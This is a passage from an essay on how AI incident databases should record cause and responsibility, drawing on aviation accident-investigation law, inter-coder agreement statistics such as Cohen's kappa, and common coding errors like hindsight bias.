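Air accident investigators would be uneasy about a field called "who decided". They work under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. The *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015), published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, states that the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and that any proceedings to apportion blame or liability must be separate.

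American law supports this with a rule of evidence. FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, the text of a federal regulation, describes accident investigations by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties". The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* bars lawyers from using any part of a Board accident report in a civil action for damages over that accident. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2010) include the Board's finding of probable cause in the barred report. They separately define a factual report of what the investigator found, which courts generally admit. Parties still dispute this boundary. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech.*, in which one side argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation is admissible, but the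 judge struck out the report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it.

The reason for writing records this way is that people who expect blame keep quiet. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, an article in the journal *Air and Space Law*, attributes investigators' chance to review crucial evidence to the no-blame principle and their independence. There are signs of the same problem in AI. Kumar and colleagues note that vendors with mature disclosure programmes become more visible in their registry of agent incidents, so a careless reader would rank the most open companies as the most dangerous. The GPT-4o column above is among the fullest of the four because OpenAI published an account of its own mistake. If databases treat such accounts as confessions, companies will disclose less in future ones.

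One argument for naming providers in incident records is that it puts pressure on them. Sidhu and colleagues argue that public databases push providers to maintain high standards of monitoring and accountability. A database that recorded only "a chatbot gave diet advice" would not have that effect. Aviation safety reports can leave out blame because regulators certify aircraft and can ground them, and courts decide on damages separately. Few AI products face comparable pressure. Leaving out names would also do little to protect informants, because the AI Incident Database works from newspapers, lawsuits and other public material, where the names may already have appeared.

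The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Annex 13 allows investigators to be specific about causes. The NTSB determines a probable cause, which can be something a particular crew or manufacturer did. According to ICAO's fact sheet *Accident Investigation*, the investigating state must make its final report public, if possible within twelve months. Investigators don't judge whether anyone deserves punishment or should pay. They routinely publish findings like "ByteDance closed the feature on 15 July", but not ones like "ByteDance was 70% at fault".

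Keeping cause separate from blame is harder with the public than on paper. Carro and Lagnado's experiments suggest that readers who see a party named as a cause also think about who misbehaved. The record should therefore state the baseline and how much choice the party had next to its name, so that a reader who sees "Luka" in a record about Italy also sees that the order left it almost no other option.

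The argument that fear of liability discourages candor applies fully to reports that companies file about themselves. *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages*, a section of American railroad law, keeps the accident reports that railroads file with the government out of suits for damages. A similar rule for AI could protect a company's incident report while leaving its logs, saved models and emails open to the courts. Injured people would lose out if the report were the only place where the company had written down what its tests found, so any such protection should come with a duty to preserve the underlying evidence.

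In China, companies file their safety assessments with provincial offices of the cyberspace administration, which can help to fine them up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) or order them to stop the service. Xin Yanyan, a governance scholar interviewed in *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026), describes this as accountability centred on administrative regulation. It may make companies careful, but it gives them little reason to be frank in their assessments.

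### A list, a ranking or percentages

To stop a harm from recurring, engineers need to know which changes, removed together, would have prevented it, such as "any two of these three components". They don't need a ranking of the changes or percentages of responsibility.

A plain list of causes also helps anyone counting incidents. An incident that followed both a regulator's order and a company's decision should count once under each, with a note that the totals across causes will exceed the number of incidents. If coders had to choose a single cause, the statistics would omit the other.

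Ranking causes is useful to someone who can act on only one of them, such as a regulator with few inspectors. The ranking needs a stated criterion, because the order depends on it. In the Doubao case, ByteDance comes first if the criterion is who could most easily have spared adult users the harm, since it could have kept the feature. The Chinese regulators come first if the criterion is whose decision affected the most services. A database can leave the ranking to its users if it records enough information for them to make one.

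Percentages of fault suit people who have a fixed sum to divide, mostly courts, insurers and companies settling with each other. If a jury has assigned percentages, the record should report them as the jury's, but an editor should not invent any.

### Whether two coders would agree

The new fields shouldn't be trusted until different people fill them in the same way. The usual test is to have two coders label the same documents separately, then compare their labels.

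The raw percentage of matching labels is misleading, because coders will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of records on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each had assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

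Suppose two coders answer "Did a deliberate change contribute to this harm?" for 100 records drawn at random from a general database. Both say yes to 2 records and no to 90. The first coder alone says yes to 4, and the second coder alone says yes to another 4. They agree on 92 records out of 100, which sounds excellent. But each said yes only 6 times, so chance alone would produce a great deal of agreement:

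pₑ = 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8872

κ = (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.29

That is poor, because the coders agreed on only 2 of the 10 records in which at least one of them saw a deliberate change. Now suppose they code a sample chosen to include more incidents that followed updates, and again disagree on 8 records.

| | Random sample | Stocked sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 2 | 35 |
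| Only the first coder yes | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second coder yes | 4 | 4 |
| Both no | 90 | 57 |
| Observed agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 89% | 52% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.83 |

Kappa depends on how common the category is, so a database that publishes a kappa should publish the counts too. The random sample is also too small to give a precise estimate. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around 0.29 runs from below zero to about 0.76, while the interval around 0.83 runs from 0.72 to 0.94. Many researchers treat 0.6 or 0.8 as a pass mark, but these thresholds are conventions.

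Each field needs its own test of agreement between coders, who will probably agree well on dates and poorly on foresight. The evidence grades are ordered, so a weighted kappa suits them better than an unweighted one. It treats "inferred" against "suggestive" as a smaller disagreement than "established" against "alleged".

The coders must not see each other's answers. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, a second person checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so the team rightly reported no agreement statistic. Their handling of doubtful cases is worth copying. They flagged 113 records in which it was debatable whether the AI agent or something else had acted. Of the events they attributed to an agent, 33% involved real harm, and they calculated that this figure could range from 27% to 42% depending on how the doubtful labels were settled. A database could publish the same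 kind of range for the share of incidents that followed a deliberate change.

Low agreement between annotators sometimes means the instructions are unclear. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced the variation but did not remove it, partly because people bring different experiences to a case. If annotators still disagree after the instructions are rewritten, the record can include both answers.

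### How coding goes wrong

Two coders can agree on a wrong label if they read the same misleading article. In August 2026 an Associated Press story about the Chinese companions appeared under different headlines. In the text that ABC News carried, technology companies "pulled the plug" to comply with new restrictions. The headline on Fortune's *'I still miss him'* (2026) said Beijing had deleted people's AI boyfriends "overnight". Coders who worked from that headline would name the Chinese government as the decision-maker and record a closure without notice, although Doubao's users had 12 days' notice. Their kappa could still be 1. Anyone who counted the two outlets as independent sources would be counting one reporter's work twice. Coders should read the whole article, look for the company's notice or the regulator's order, and record which kind of source supports each field.

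Automatic classification adds a further risk, because a language model that must fill in a cause will usually supply one, as the OECD monitor's model did for the Chinese shutdowns. Software is good at extracting dates, version names and quotations for a person to check. The fields for the baseline, what prompted the decision, and foresight need judgement about things that an article may never mention. If a database automates those fields, the software needs to be able to answer "unknown", and its answers should be tested against those of coders who have read more than the press coverage.

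Allegations can come to be treated as facts as they move from a complaint to an article to a database field. Kumar and colleagues point out that a quotation shows that a source made a claim but doesn't validate its details. The record should therefore name the source of each contested entry. In Tessa's case, that means including two statements about the contract, one from each chief executive. Noting the source's interest also helps, since Luka described the same removal differently to its customers and to the Italian regulator. The people who code incidents also have interests. Kumar and colleagues, for example, disclose that their employer sells security products for the kind of systems they catalogue.

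Hindsight bias is the hardest of these faults to catch, because the person committing it feels well informed. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI wrote that its expert testers' impressions "were hinting at something important". Before the release, those impressions were a vague unease among otherwise good results, and OpenAI expected the update to be so subtle that it didn't announce it in advance. A coder who knows the outcome will read the unease as a warning that OpenAI ignored. To judge whether it was one, the coder would need to know how often testers feel the same way about updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI hasn't published that figure.

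The same caution applies to Eugenia Kuyda's remark about Replika, "We knew it", which she made after the outcry had begun. Her late-January assurance to worried users is better evidence because it shows she knew people feared the loss before the filters took full effect.

Two coders can split the work to guard against hindsight. The first, who hasn't heard about the harm, reads only what existed before the release, such as test results, internal messages and the risk assessment, and lists what seems likely to go wrong. The second, who knows the outcome, checks whether the harm is on that list. This is impossible for famous cases, where everybody knows what happened, and slow for all the others. It is probably worth doing only when something depends on the foresight field, such as a penalty or a public finding that a company had been warned.
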